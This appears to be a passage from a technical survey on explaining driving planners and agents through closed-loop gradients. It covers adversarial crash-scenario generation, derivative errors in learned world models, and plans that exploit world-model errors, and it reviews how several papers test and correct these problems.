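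Other papers use simpler tests of whether a crash was avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a crash as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 meters of space to one side or enough distance to stop. It calls the result only "weak evidence" of a correctable weakness. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tests planners in scenes where a reference braking response avoids a crash. Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often in these scenes than in the original ones, and almost all the additional failures were collisions where the planner was at fault.

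### From a crash to an explanation

Comparing the recorded scene with the generated one suggests which change in traffic makes the planner fail. A single pair may be unusual, so Rempe and colleagues grouped the crashes by the other vehicle's position and heading. Head-on crashes were the most common. In most head-on crashes and crashes from behind, no setting of the rule-based planner helped, because it strictly follows its lane and can't swerve into another. This is a good explanation because it identifies a missing ability and is based on runs of the real planner. But the researchers had built the planner and already knew of this limitation, so the result shows that the method can find a known flaw. Adding lane changes and rerunning the same scenes would test the explanation directly.

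The scenes also showed a trade-off between safety in emergencies and safety in ordinary traffic. Tuning the planner on both kinds of scene lowered its crash rate in held-out dangerous scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it in ordinary ones from 4.6% to 6.0%. Giving the planner a second set of parameters for dangerous situations mostly solved this problem.

A STRIVE scene usually contains too many changes to explain a single crash well. The search can change every vehicle at once, and it constrains the attacker least, so many of the differences from the recording may be irrelevant. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines a necessary explanation as a minimal set of elements whose change alters the outcome of a failed run. One could apply this standard to STRIVE by returning vehicles to their recorded paths, one at a time and in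 groups, and rerunning the planner to see which changes are necessary for the crash.

*CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) changes only one vehicle from the start. It selects the vehicle using a danger score which, at crossings, is higher the faster two vehicles approach each other and the closer together they would arrive. When only this choice varied, changing the selected vehicle led to a crash in 11.0% of runs, compared with 10.0% for a random vehicle. The average departure from the recorded motion was 0.72 meters with the selected vehicle and 1.02 meters with a random one. Using the score therefore did more to reduce the size of the explanation, measured as the change to the recorded motion, than to raise the crash rate. But the score depends only on positions and speeds, so it would select the same vehicle for two planners with very different weaknesses.

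In some STRIVE crashes, the planner's own actions are part of the causal chain. In several scenes, a vehicle ahead braked suddenly, the planner braked in response, and a third vehicle hit the planner's vehicle from behind. A closed-loop explanation should include the vehicle that braked first. Rempe and colleagues added a penalty to discourage such crashes because they wanted scenes that would help improve the planner.

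### Crash types that come from the gradient

Yin, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *ReGentS*, moved KING from synthetic traffic to recordings from the self-driving company Waymo and found that many of the crashes it generated were unrealistic or useless. Vehicles ahead of the planner swung left and right for no reason, and vehicles behind ran into it. This happened because the search minimized the distance between the planner's car and the other vehicle. Inaccurate derivatives were not to blame, since the simulator was differentiable and they used exact gradients.

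A simplified calculation shows why. Measure all angles from the direction in which the planner's car is heading. Let the other car lie in direction α and point in direction ψ. If it moves at speed *v* for a short time Δ*t*, the distance *d* between the cars changes with its heading at the rate

∂*d*/∂ψ ≈ *v* Δ*t* sin(α − ψ)

Suppose the other car is straight ahead (α = 0) and points 2 degrees to the left. The rate is negative, so turning further left reduces the distance, because a car driving diagonally pulls ahead more slowly. A human driver who wanted to cause a collision would brake, but the search also turns the wheel. At 10 degrees the effect is about five times as strong, so each update makes the next one larger. For a car directly behind (α = 180°), the sign flips, so the search lines the car up with the planner's car and produces a rear-end crash.

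The search could also keep targeting whichever vehicle was closest on average, even a stationary one. Yin and colleagues canceled steering updates for vehicles caught in the diverging pattern and excluded vehicles that were stationary or stayed behind the planner. The planner crashed in 51 of the 200 scenes before the search, so it was already far from competent. In the other 149 scenes, their version caused crashes in 90 and KING in 73.

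STRIVE passes its accelerations through a similar formula, so it may share the bias, although its prior discourages strange swerves. It also ignores attackers behind the planner. Such exclusions make sense for producing training data, but they can hide a real flaw in the planner, such as braking for no reason and getting hit from behind. How often each crash type appears therefore depends on the search as well as the planner. Comparing two planners under the same search is more informative, because the search's bias affects both results.

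### A stand-in built from the planner's own parts

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) did this with SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two planners that work from camera images. In both, a perception network turns the images into features, and a planning head turns the features into a path. The planners are neural networks, but a gradient from the path to another car's motion would also have to pass through the program that renders the images. Rendering one scene took about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, and one attack would have needed about sixty renderings.

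Their stand-in keeps the planner's own head, with its weights frozen, and replaces only what comes before it. A small adapter *A* converts a description *b* of the scene, with the exact positions of vehicles and lanes, into the features that the head expects:

π̂(*b*) = head(*A*(*b*))

Training minimizes ‖*A*(*b*) − *c*‖² + 0.1 ‖π̂(*b*) − τ‖², where *c* is the features the planner computed from the actual images and τ is the path it chose. The adapter has 0.83 million weights, compared with 86 to 92 million in the planners. Unlike STRIVE's stand-in, this one contains the network that makes the real planner's decisions.

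The stand-in receives exact positions, so it leaves out perception. Seyam and colleagues justify this by showing that the planners had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their crashes. They counted a vehicle as detected if the planner found it at least half the time. A crash in which the planner detected a car but misjudged its speed would therefore count toward the 96%, but the stand-in would not reproduce the mistake.

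The researchers compared each stand-in with the real planner on 5,119 recorded situations. SparseDrive's stand-in deviated from SparseDrive's path by 0.620 meters on average, about as much as SparseDrive deviated from the human driver's path (0.609 meters). For DiffusionDrive, the figures were 0.643 and 0.575 meters. This is a weak test, because a stand-in that repeated the human's path would have scored slightly better. Predicted collisions are more informative, and the table gives their counts, derived from the published percentages.

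| Situations in which the chosen path led to a collision | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Real planner | 82 | 68 |
| Stand-in | 78 | 55 |
| Both | 47 | 37 |

When the stand-in predicted a collision, the real planner collided in 60% to 67% of cases, about 40 to 50 times the usual rate. But the stand-in missed over 40% of the real planner's collisions. These misses are acceptable for generating training scenes, as Seyam and colleagues argue, but they are a bigger problem for an analyst who wants to know all the ways a planner fails.

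These were ordinary situations, but the search is for extraordinary ones. Seyam and colleagues therefore rendered 50 attacks per planner as video and ran the real planners on them. SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. In the remaining scenes, an explanation of why the planner hits the attacker would describe a failure that the real planner didn't have. The researchers had already rejected 15% of attacks as unavoidable because no path cleared the attacker by 4 meters after a one-second reaction delay. That delay makes the test more realistic than STRIVE's, although the search for an escape path still uses the attacker's future path.

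They then trained each planner further on the scenes, with a safe escape as the correct answer. The table shows crash rates in NeuroNCAP, a test that renders its images with a different method.

| Additional training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Aimed at SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Aimed at DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

Each planner improved most on its own scenes, so the stand-ins must have captured something specific to each planner. DiffusionDrive's crash rate was 30.8% both after training on SparseDrive's scenes and after training on hand-scripted scenes with the same kind of escape. Attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and sudden braking.

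Seyam and colleagues conclude that the stand-in's gradients encode each planner's particular weaknesses, but the results don't quite establish this, because the search also uses the stand-in's predicted paths to select the closest attack. This selection alone could make the scenes specific to a planner. They checked that the gradients were finite and similar in size across scenes, but not that they matched the real planner's responses. They could test this by moving the attacker slightly, rendering both versions, and comparing the change in the real planner's path with the change the gradient predicts.

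### When traffic and planner are both approximations

If a crash happens when the real planner is run, an error in the stand-in can't be the cause, but the simulated traffic may still be wrong. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, found that learned traffic models can fail when something outside the model controls one of the cars, as a planner under test does. They first let each model move every vehicle, then forced one car to follow its recorded path. In one scene, this car stopped at a yellow light and the simulated car behind drove into it. In a planner test, an analyst could easily blame the planner for such a crash.

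The traffic became noticeably less realistic in 16.7% of scenes with the model TrafficBots, 35.6% with GUMP and 0.6% with SMART. GUMP had a better overall realism score than TrafficBots, so a good score doesn't rule out this problem. Schofield and colleagues reduced TrafficBots' rate to 7.2% by sometimes forcing vehicles onto their recorded paths during training. STRIVE avoids some of the problem because its traffic reacts to the stand-in, but only if the stand-in closely matches the real planner.

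The influence that a model learns between vehicles may also be unreliable. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, measured how much each surrounding vehicle helped networks predict a car's path. Many vehicles made the predictions worse, and the ones that helped varied considerably between training runs of the same network. If a traffic model has the same weakness, its gradients may attribute a crash to one vehicle and, after retraining, to another.

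These errors require different checks:

| Possible error | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The stand-in crashes but the planner would not | Run the real planner in the generated scene | Unrealistic traffic |
| The stand-in responds to the wrong vehicles | Move one vehicle slightly and rerun the real planner | Wrong reactions by other drivers |
| No driver could have avoided the crash | Look for an escape after a reaction delay | An attacker that no real driver resembles |
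| The traffic ignores the planner's car | Force that car onto its recorded path and compare the traffic with the recording | Errors in situations that nobody recorded |
| The blame depends on the training run | Retrain the traffic model and repeat the analysis | Errors that all the runs share |

The attacker's behavior just before the crash is the hardest part to check, because STRIVE's recordings contain no collisions to compare it with. The search also pushes the attacker toward the kind of motion least represented in the traffic model's training data.

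## World models that predict well but have wrong gradients

Researchers usually judge a world model by how closely its predictions match what happened. A closed-loop gradient depends on how those predictions change when the input changes slightly. Training doesn't directly optimize this sensitivity, so a model with nearly perfect predictions can have badly wrong derivatives.

### Why accurate values don't guarantee accurate derivatives

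Chen (2026), in *BlinkMimic*, a paper on teaching a simulated humanoid robot to copy human movements, gives a compact example. Take the true dynamics *F* and add a small, fast ripple:

*F̂*(*z*) = *F*(*z*) + ε sin(*z*/ε²)

The ripple is only ε high, so the prediction is never off by more than ε, but the ripple's slope can reach 1/ε. As ε shrinks, the predictions improve while the largest derivative error grows. If ε is 0.01, every prediction is correct to within 0.01, but the derivative can be off by 100.

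Trained networks rarely contain such regular ripples, but ordinary prediction errors can have a similar effect. Suppose a model's error is at most ε at every state. The estimated effect of changing the input by δ is the difference between two predictions, so it can be off by up to 2ε, or 2ε/δ per unit of change. With ε = 0.01, the error per unit is at most 0.02 for a change of 1, but up to 2 for a change of 0.01. A derivative is the limit as δ approaches zero, where this bound becomes infinite. A model can therefore be reliable about the effect of moving a buzzsaw across the screen but not about the effect of moving it by a hundredth of a pixel.

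### An explanation that reverses

A wrong derivative can also have the wrong sign. Suppose a robot tries to stop at a mark on the floor. Its state is its distance to the right of the mark, and

next state = state + *b* × action,  action = −state

In the real environment, *b* is 0.95. A robot that starts 1 meter to the right of the mark pushes left with strength 1 and ends up 0.05 meters to the right of it. The robot then pushes left again, with strength 0.05. The world model has learned a *b* of 1.05, so in the model the first push carries the robot 0.05 meters past the mark, and the robot then pushes back to the right.

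The derivative of the next action with respect to the first state is *b* − 1, which is −0.05 in the real environment and +0.05 in the model. The model's predicted position is off by a tenth of the starting distance, but its derivative has the wrong sign. An analyst using the model would conclude that the second push corrects an overshoot, when it actually finishes an incomplete move.

The sign is fragile because the first state affects the next one along two paths that nearly cancel. The path through the world contributes 1, and the path through the agent's action contributes −*b*. An error of about 10% in one of them is twice as large as their sum. Such near-cancellation is likely to be common with competent agents, since a good controller cancels disturbances.

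The sign reversal is less serious if the analyst looks only at the size of the derivative, because both values are small and the starting position hardly affects the second push in either case. The sign matters if the analyst wants to know the direction of the influence, or if a saliency map rescales its values so that even a tiny influence looks bright. The error also depends on the number of steps. For the action after the second push, the derivative is −0.0025 in both the model and the real environment, because the factor 1 − *b* appears twice and its sign cancels.

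### Wrong signs in policy training

Fröhlich, Lefarov and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, studied almost the same system but differentiated with respect to the policy instead of the state. In their environment, the next state is the state plus the action, and the action is θ times the state. The state starts at 1, and the reward at each of 60 steps is exp(−(*s*/0.05)²), which is substantial only when the state is within about 0.1 of zero. The sign of the derivative of the average reward with respect to θ determines whether training should raise or lower θ. They computed this derivative in the real system and in models with slightly wrong coefficients, and found that even small errors could reverse its sign.

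In the real system, each step multiplies the state by 1 + θ, so the best θ is −1. If a model multiplies the action by 1.05, its best θ is about −0.952. For any θ between these two values, lowering θ improves the real reward but reduces the reward in the model, so the model's gradient has the wrong sign. Outside this range the signs agree, as long as both systems are stable. A more accurate model makes the range narrower, but one end of it is always the real system's best θ. As with the robot, the sign is therefore least reliable for an agent that is already good.

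Fröhlich and colleagues' remedy uses a recorded trajectory to correct the model *f*:

next state = recorded next state + *f*(state, action) − *f*(recorded state, recorded action)

If the policy repeats the recorded actions, the two predictions cancel and the rollout reproduces the recording exactly. If it acts differently, the model supplies only the difference. In the toy system, this correction made the gradient much more accurate and its sign more robust, although the sign could still be wrong. In tests on four robot-control tasks in two physics simulators, the correction made little difference in MuJoCo, but in PyBullet the corrected method learned good policies while the uncorrected one barely learned.

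Fröhlich and colleagues' correction helps explanations less than it helps training, because it can make a rollout match reality perfectly and still leave the gradient with the wrong sign. The recorded states are constants, so they drop out under differentiation, and the derivatives still come entirely from the model. If we apply the correction to the robot at the mark, the rollout correctly places it 0.05 meters to the right, but the derivative of its next action is still +0.05. The correction helps in training because the derivative of the reward also depends on which side of zero the state is on, and the correction puts the state on the correct side.

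### How derivative errors build up over time

Over several steps, the model's errors at each step combine. Chen derives a formula for the result. Write *M*ₖ for *A*ₖ + *B*ₖ*K*ₖ, the closed-loop gradient's factor at step *k*. Let *x*ₜ be the derivative of the state at step *t* with respect to the policy's parameters. A hat marks the world model's version of a quantity, and Δ marks the model's version minus the true one. Then

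*x̂*ₜ − *x*ₜ = Σ_{*k*<*t*} Φ̂(*t*, *k*+1) [Δ*M*ₖ *x*ₖ + Δ*B*ₖ Πₖ + *B̂*ₖ ΔΠₖ]

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ*M*ₖ *x*ₖ | By step *k*, the parameters have already changed the state by *x*ₖ. The model passes this change on to the next state incorrectly. |
| Δ*B*ₖ Πₖ | The parameters also change the action at step *k* directly, by Πₖ. The model gets the effect of that action wrong. |
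| *B̂*ₖ ΔΠₖ | The model's rollout has reached a different state from the real one, where the same parameters change the action by a different amount. |
| Φ̂(*t*, *k*+1) | The product of the model's closed-loop factors from step *k*+1 to step *t*−1. It carries the error made at step *k* forward to step *t*. |

Because of the ΔΠ term, errors in predicted values can cause errors in derivatives. Chen illustrates this with an environment where the next state equals the action and a model where it equals the action plus 1. At every step, the derivative of the next state with respect to the action is the same in both. But if the policy multiplies the state by θ, and both θ and the first state are 1, the derivative of the state after two steps with respect to θ is 2 in the environment and 3 in the model.

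An explanation asks about an earlier state instead of the policy's parameters. The parameters then stay fixed, so the two terms with Π disappear. If *x*ₖ now stands for the derivative of the state at step *k* with respect to the first state, what remains is

*x̂*ₜ − *x*ₜ = Σ_{*k*<*t*} Φ̂(*t*, *k*+1) Δ*M*ₖ *x*ₖ,  with Δ*M*ₖ = Δ*A*ₖ + Δ*B*ₖ*K*ₖ + *B̂*ₖΔ*K*ₖ

Δ*K* appears even though the analyst has the agent's actual policy, because the analyst evaluates that policy at the wrong state. For example, an agent that would react strongly to a nearby obstacle may hardly react if the model places the obstacle farther away.

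In the earlier worked example of a self-correcting agent, each step multiplies the state by 0.7. Suppose a model uses 0.8 instead. Over two steps, its derivative with respect to the first state is 0.64, while the true one is 0.49. The first step's error of 0.1 is multiplied by the model's next factor, 0.8, and contributes 0.08 to the difference. The second step's error of 0.1 is multiplied by the true first factor, 0.7, and contributes the other 0.07. After ten steps, the model's derivative is 0.107 and the true one is 0.028. The absolute error has fallen from 0.15 to about 0.08, but the model's derivative is now almost four times the true one. If the factors were above 1, the absolute error would grow too.

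Chen also measured how quickly such errors build up in a realistic model. The robot has 29 joints and chooses an action 50 times per second. Chen compared the model's derivatives of the reward with respect to the actions against the effects of small changes to those actions in the simulator:

| Steps covered | Time | Correlation between model and simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 seconds | 0.95–0.98 |
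| 8 | 0.16 seconds | 0.80–0.89 |
| 32 | 0.64 seconds | Low |

The model's values were much more accurate than its long-range derivatives. At one point in training, it overestimated the total reward over 32 steps by only about 0.6%. Errors in the model may not fully explain the low correlation between its derivatives and the simulator's, because the simulator's derivatives can change abruptly when a foot touches the ground. Either way, an analyst could not trust this model's gradients to explain an action by something that happened half a second earlier. The measurement also took the actions as given, so it left out errors that enter through the agent's reactions.

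Yet Chen used this model to train a policy that could follow all 40 recorded movements after 3.4 minutes on one graphics card. Chen attributes this to the accurate short-range gradients and to a critic. Each update also averages over 2,048 starting states, which cancels some errors, and later updates can fix earlier mistakes. An explanation of a single decision doesn't benefit from this averaging or correction, so successful training through a world model is weak evidence that its gradients can explain individual actions.

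### Mistaking a distractor for an effect of the agent's actions

A model can also learn an influence that doesn't exist. Suppose a lamp flickers on its own while a robot moves its arm, and the model learns that the movement affects the lamp. If the robot later reacts to the lamp, the closed-loop gradient will contain a false path from the arm movement through the lamp to the reaction.

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, tested how well learned derivatives distinguish what an agent's actions affect from what they don't. They used simulated control tasks in which the observation is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. To each observation they added 50 distractors, which are numbers the actions cannot affect. Some were noise, but most imitated the scale and rhythm of real joint readings, and a few drifted over time the way rewards often do. They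 trained a network to predict the next observation from the current one and the action, and ranked the numbers by the average size of each one's derivative with respect to the action.

The measure of success was F1, which combines the share of selected numbers that are correct with the share of correct numbers that were selected. A perfect score is 1. Gradient attribution scored only 0.44 to 0.50, so about half of its selections were distractors. Random selections of the right size would have scored between 0.09 and 0.23, so the gradients contained some information. However, in a task where an arm must reach a target, an agent that saw only the numbers selected by gradient attribution earned a reward of 5, compared with 925 for an agent that saw exactly the right ones.

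Liu and colleagues argue that the network does not distinguish correlation from control. To test this, they added 12 more distractors and a hidden process that could influence both these distractors and the agent's actions. The table shows F1 scores averaged over three tasks.

| Method | Hidden process inactive | Hidden process influences both |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 0.56 | 0.46 |
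| Statistical dependence on the action | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Randomized actions | 0.93 | 0.95 |

As expected, the method based on statistical dependence failed when there was a hidden common cause. But gradient attribution did badly even without one, so confounding can explain only part of its failure. It may also fail because an action changes a joint's speed first and its angle only slightly within one step. The angle's true derivative is then so small that spurious derivatives for the distractors can exceed it. A model can have these spurious derivatives and still predict the distractors almost perfectly.

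Liu and colleagues' method collects 80 runs under a simple exploratory policy and 80 under completely random actions, then tests, without a world model, whether each number changes differently in the two groups. Random actions can't depend on a hidden cause, so they break the false association. The experiments take two to three minutes on one processor core. The basic test misses numbers whose average level shifts while their step-to-step changes stay the same, but adding a test of the average fixes this. The comparison changed both the data and the way of measuring influence, so it would be useful to train the prediction network on the random actions too and see how much its gradients improve.

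Finding out what actions affect is also only part of explaining an agent. A flickering lamp that the robot can't control may still cause its next action. The test with random actions would rule out only that the earlier arm movement affected the lamp.

### Roundabout gradient paths in transformers

The architecture of a world model also affects its gradients. In a transformer, each output can draw directly on any earlier input, so gradients normally pass well over long sequences. A transformer world model might therefore connect a late event directly to its early cause.

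Ma and colleagues found that this advantage disappears in a rollout. Their history world model predicts each state from all earlier states and actions, but the earlier states are themselves predictions. A gradient can go directly from the eleventh state to the first or pass through any combination of the nine states in between, which gives 512 paths even without counting the agent's actions. Ma and colleagues call the unnecessarily long paths "circuitous" and prove that these paths can make the policy gradient grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the transformer's own derivatives are bounded.

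The extra paths also make it harder to separate the agent's influence from the world's. If the real environment's next state depends only on its current state and action, the first state can influence the eleventh only through the states in between. A history model can link the two directly and still predict correctly, even though the environment has no such path.

Ma and colleagues' solution is an actions world model, which predicts every later state from the first state and the actions alone:

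*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*s*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

With a single layer of self-attention, the transformer's basic operation, the policy gradient provably grows at most with the cube of the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps multiplies this limit by eight, whereas it would square a limit that grew exponentially. On eight control problems, policies trained through such a transformer continued to do well beyond 100 steps, while those trained through the other world models struggled.

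A gradient that works better for optimization isn't necessarily more accurate. One experiment used a chaotic double pendulum. The agent chooses the inner pendulum's starting angle and is rewarded for how close both pendulums end up to a target position. The true gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps, and so did the history model's. The actions model's gradient stayed stable, so over many steps it must have been far from the true derivative. It worked better for training because it followed the overall shape of the reward and ignored the tiny, steep variations. An analyst who wants to know the effect of a moderate change might also prefer it, but should not present it as the environment's true derivative.

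The actions model also can't represent some causes that an analyst may want to find. Suppose a boulder rolls toward an agent for 20 steps. In this model, the boulder's position at step 10 can affect its position at step 20 only by changing what the agent does, because later predictions don't use the predicted position at step 10. If the agent doesn't react to the boulder until the end, the boulder's position at step 10 gets no credit for where the boulder ends up, and only the first state can get that credit.

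### Taking derivatives along real trajectories

Some of these errors disappear if the states come from the real trajectory and only the derivatives come from the world model, as suggested earlier. *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2025) uses this approach to train robots. At each step, a physics simulator computes the next state, and a learned model predicts it from the same state and action. The rollout continues from the simulator's state, but backpropagation treats that state as if the model had produced it.

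Using the simulator's states nearly doubled final performance on average, compared with an otherwise identical method that continued from the model's own predictions. In five environments where the simulator could also provide its own derivatives, policy gradients computed along the simulator's trajectories were closer in direction to the simulator's policy gradient than those computed along the model's predicted trajectories. This is better evidence than the improved performance, because it tests the gradients themselves. Still, two gradients can point in similar directions overall while individual entries have opposite signs, and an explanation may depend on one of those entries.

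The approach removes the Δ*K* term from the formula for accumulated errors, because the policy now receives the states that really occurred. It also keeps small prediction errors from carrying the rollout into unrealistic states, but the model's errors in *A* and *B* remain. For the robot at the mark, the model's *b* is 1.05 at every state, so its derivative is +0.05 on the real trajectory too.

Amigo and colleagues used a simple network that predicts a vector of physical quantities, which they note is poorly suited to images. An analyst of an image-based agent could encode each real frame as a latent and take the derivatives at that latent, but would then also depend on the encoder. The approach also works only for recorded events. To explain what an agent would do in a situation that never occurred, an analyst must still rely on the model's predictions or create the situation in the real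 environment.

### Shaping the model's derivatives during training

Another option is to improve the derivatives themselves. Chen's world model has some physics built in. It predicts how the robot's speed changes and calculates most of the change in position from that, so it has less to learn about how position depends on speed. Because the robot is symmetrical, the model also trains on mirror images of the recordings. In the final version of the method, removing both features didn't slow training, but it lowered the average score from 0.860 to 0.854. In an earlier version, adding them cut the number of training rounds needed by 19%. Built-in physics is most useful when the analyst knows the relevant laws, which is less likely for a video game or the behavior of other drivers.

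Jacobian regularization requires no such knowledge. Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, add a penalty to the training loss of a world model:

new loss = original loss + λ‖*J*‖

Here *J* is the model's Jacobian, ‖*J*‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and λ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. The penalty discourages strong responses to small changes in the input. Fang and colleagues derive a limit on how far an initial encoding error can push a rollout off course, and this limit shrinks with the Jacobian.

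Agents were tested on two simulated walking tasks after noise was added to the images or gravity was reduced from its normal value of 9.8. The table shows average rewards over five trials.

| Task and condition | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, unchanged | 967 | 967 |
| Walker, heavy image noise | 333 | 619 |
| Walker, gravity of 2 | 381 | 679 |
| Quadruped, unchanged | 968 | 972 |
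| Quadruped, heavy image noise | 194 | 242 |
| Quadruped, gravity of 6 | 875 | 753 |

The penalty usually made the agents more robust without hurting their performance under normal conditions, although the quadruped did worse under moderately reduced gravity. But these experiments measured rewards and didn't test whether the model's derivatives became more accurate.

Fang and colleagues' penalty should help against spurious ripples like the one in Chen's example, because these ripples have steep slopes that contribute little to accurate predictions. But it depends on the size of the derivatives, not their error, so it also shrinks correct ones. If an environment does amplify small disturbances, a heavily penalized model will make an early event look less important than it was.

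The penalty can even reverse an explanation. Suppose the robot's true *b* is 1.05, so it overshoots the mark and pushes back. If the recorded actions vary little, reducing the model's response to the action won't make its predictions much worse. The penalty might then lower the model's *b* to 0.95 while leaving the response to the state almost unchanged. The derivative of the next action would change from +0.05 to −0.05, and the explanation would wrongly present the corrective push as a continuation of the first.

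## Optimized states outside the model's training data

A wrong derivative distorts the explanation of a state the analyst has already chosen. If the analyst instead searches for a state, such as one that would make an agent brake, the model's errors also affect which state the search finds. The search keeps whatever scores best in the model, even if it scores well only because the model is wrong about it. Most of the evidence for this comes from planning, where an optimizer searches for actions that reach a goal.

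### Why a search finds the model's errors

Write the predicted cost *Ĉ* of an input *x*, such as its distance from a goal, as the true cost *C* plus the model's error *E*. Then

∇*Ĉ*(*x*) = ∇*C*(*x*) + ∇*E*(*x*)

Early in the search, the true cost *C* usually falls steeply, so ∇*C* makes up most of the gradient. Near the minimum of *C*, ∇*C* is close to zero, so the search mostly follows ∇*E* toward inputs whose cost the model underestimates. ∇*E* can be large even where *E* is tiny, as Chen's ripple example showed.

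Searches without gradients have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's errors about them are random, with an average of zero. The model will typically underestimate the cost of the plan with the lowest predicted cost by about three standard deviations. A model can therefore be accurate on average but badly wrong about the plan the search returns.

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) describe planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. They trained a network on about half a million steps from a simulated chemical reactor and used gradients to plan 30 hours of settings for its three valves. The plan changed the settings abruptly, and when they ran it in the simulator, the reactor departed from the model's prediction and exceeded its pressure limit. They expect more efficient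 optimizers to find such plans more easily. In a task with a running robot, a gradient-based planner did exploit the model's errors more than one that sampled plans at random.

### Plans that work only in the model

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how often plans that a world model predicts will reach the goal fail when executed. It calls these plans adversarial, and those that succeed genuine. The paper tests three released world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, all of which predict latents instead of images.

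Most of the tests used the cross-entropy method (CEM). In each round, CEM samples 300 action sequences, has the model predict where each one leads, and keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal. The next round samples new sequences around these 30. The other planner, MPPI, also works by sampling, so neither uses gradients.

Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round of optimization. In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door into another room. With DINO-WM, CEM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Their "adversarial rate" is how often the final plan fails on problems that were solved in at least one round.

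| World model | Task | Rate with CEM | Rate with MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 52% | 68% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM | Reacher (robot arm) | 47% | not tested |
| LeWM | Cube (moving a cube) | 16% | 17% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | 7% | 7% |
| LeWM | Push-T (pushing a block) | 8% | not tested |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | 6% | not tested |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | 0% | not tested |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | 0% | not tested |

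The low rates may not reflect exploitation, since a plan that ends right at the edge of the goal could succeed in one round and fail in the next by chance. The evidence for exploitation is better for Wall, where Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. In round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost. By round 20, only 44% did, so CEM was choosing largely based on model error.

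They also traced the problem to the recordings that DINO-WM learned from, in which an action moves the agent twice as far in the images as in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so its predicted positions move only half as far as they should, and the adversarial plans use actions that are too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions reduced CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. The highest rates in the table therefore come partly from a data flaw that other models may not share.

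The model usually predicted normal-looking futures for these failed plans. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real frame is. So a model can be wrong even when its predicted latent is in distribution, because the actions may not lead to that state. No score that Tian and colleagues computed from the predictions reliably separated adversarial from genuine plans. The best reached 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

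### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' repair, the round-trip check, compares a plan's actions with the changes that the world model predicts. It uses a second, small network that takes two consecutive latents and estimates the actions that led from one to the other. The network learns this from real frames in the world model's training data.

During planning, the world model predicts the latents for each candidate plan, and the small network *g* estimates the actions from those latents alone. If the estimates don't match the planned actions, the predicted future is not one that these actions would normally produce, and the plan receives a penalty.

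The three world models predict one latent for every block of five actions, and many different blocks connect the same two latents. Moving right by 3 and then left by 1 has the same result as moving right by 1 twice. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the actions in a block. In TwoRoom, it predicted this sum almost perfectly, but a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average. For a plan with *H* blocks, the mismatch is

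*r* = (1/*H*) Σₜ ‖*g*(*ẑ*ₜ, *ẑ*ₜ₊₁) − (sum of the planned actions in block *t*)‖²

and the planner minimizes

predicted cost + β × (σ_cost/σ_r) × *r*

where each σ is the spread of that quantity among the current candidates, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The check doesn't have to identify every adversarial plan. It only has to penalize adversarial plans enough more than genuine ones to outweigh the model's mistaken preference.

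The idea builds on *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), which compares each action separately. The table shows how often CEM's plan succeeded without replanning.

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| CEM, stopped at its best round | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Check on each action | 64% | 71% | 78% |
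| Check on the sum of each block | 76% | 79% | 81% |

On Wall, the check reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%, although it did not correct the world model's error about positions. The gains were smaller when the agent could replan. Success rose from 70% to 81% on Cube and from 88% to 89% on Wall.

The check reduced success for five of the six planners with low adversarial rates, sometimes only slightly but in one case from 67% to 52%. Success on Wall with the check also fell, from 76% to 65%, when Tian and colleagues doubled the number of search rounds. This may be because the planner now optimizes against two networks and can find inputs that both get wrong.

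Similar comparisons are useful beyond planning. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict observations and actions together, and found that agreement between the actions and the predicted changes distinguishes successful rollouts from failed ones. *World Action Verifier* (2026) combines forward and inverse predictions to improve the world model itself.

### Retraining the model

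In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) change the world model instead of the planner. They start from DINO-WM, a world model trained on recorded trajectories, and plan with gradients. This kind of planning can lead to action sequences unlike any in the recordings.

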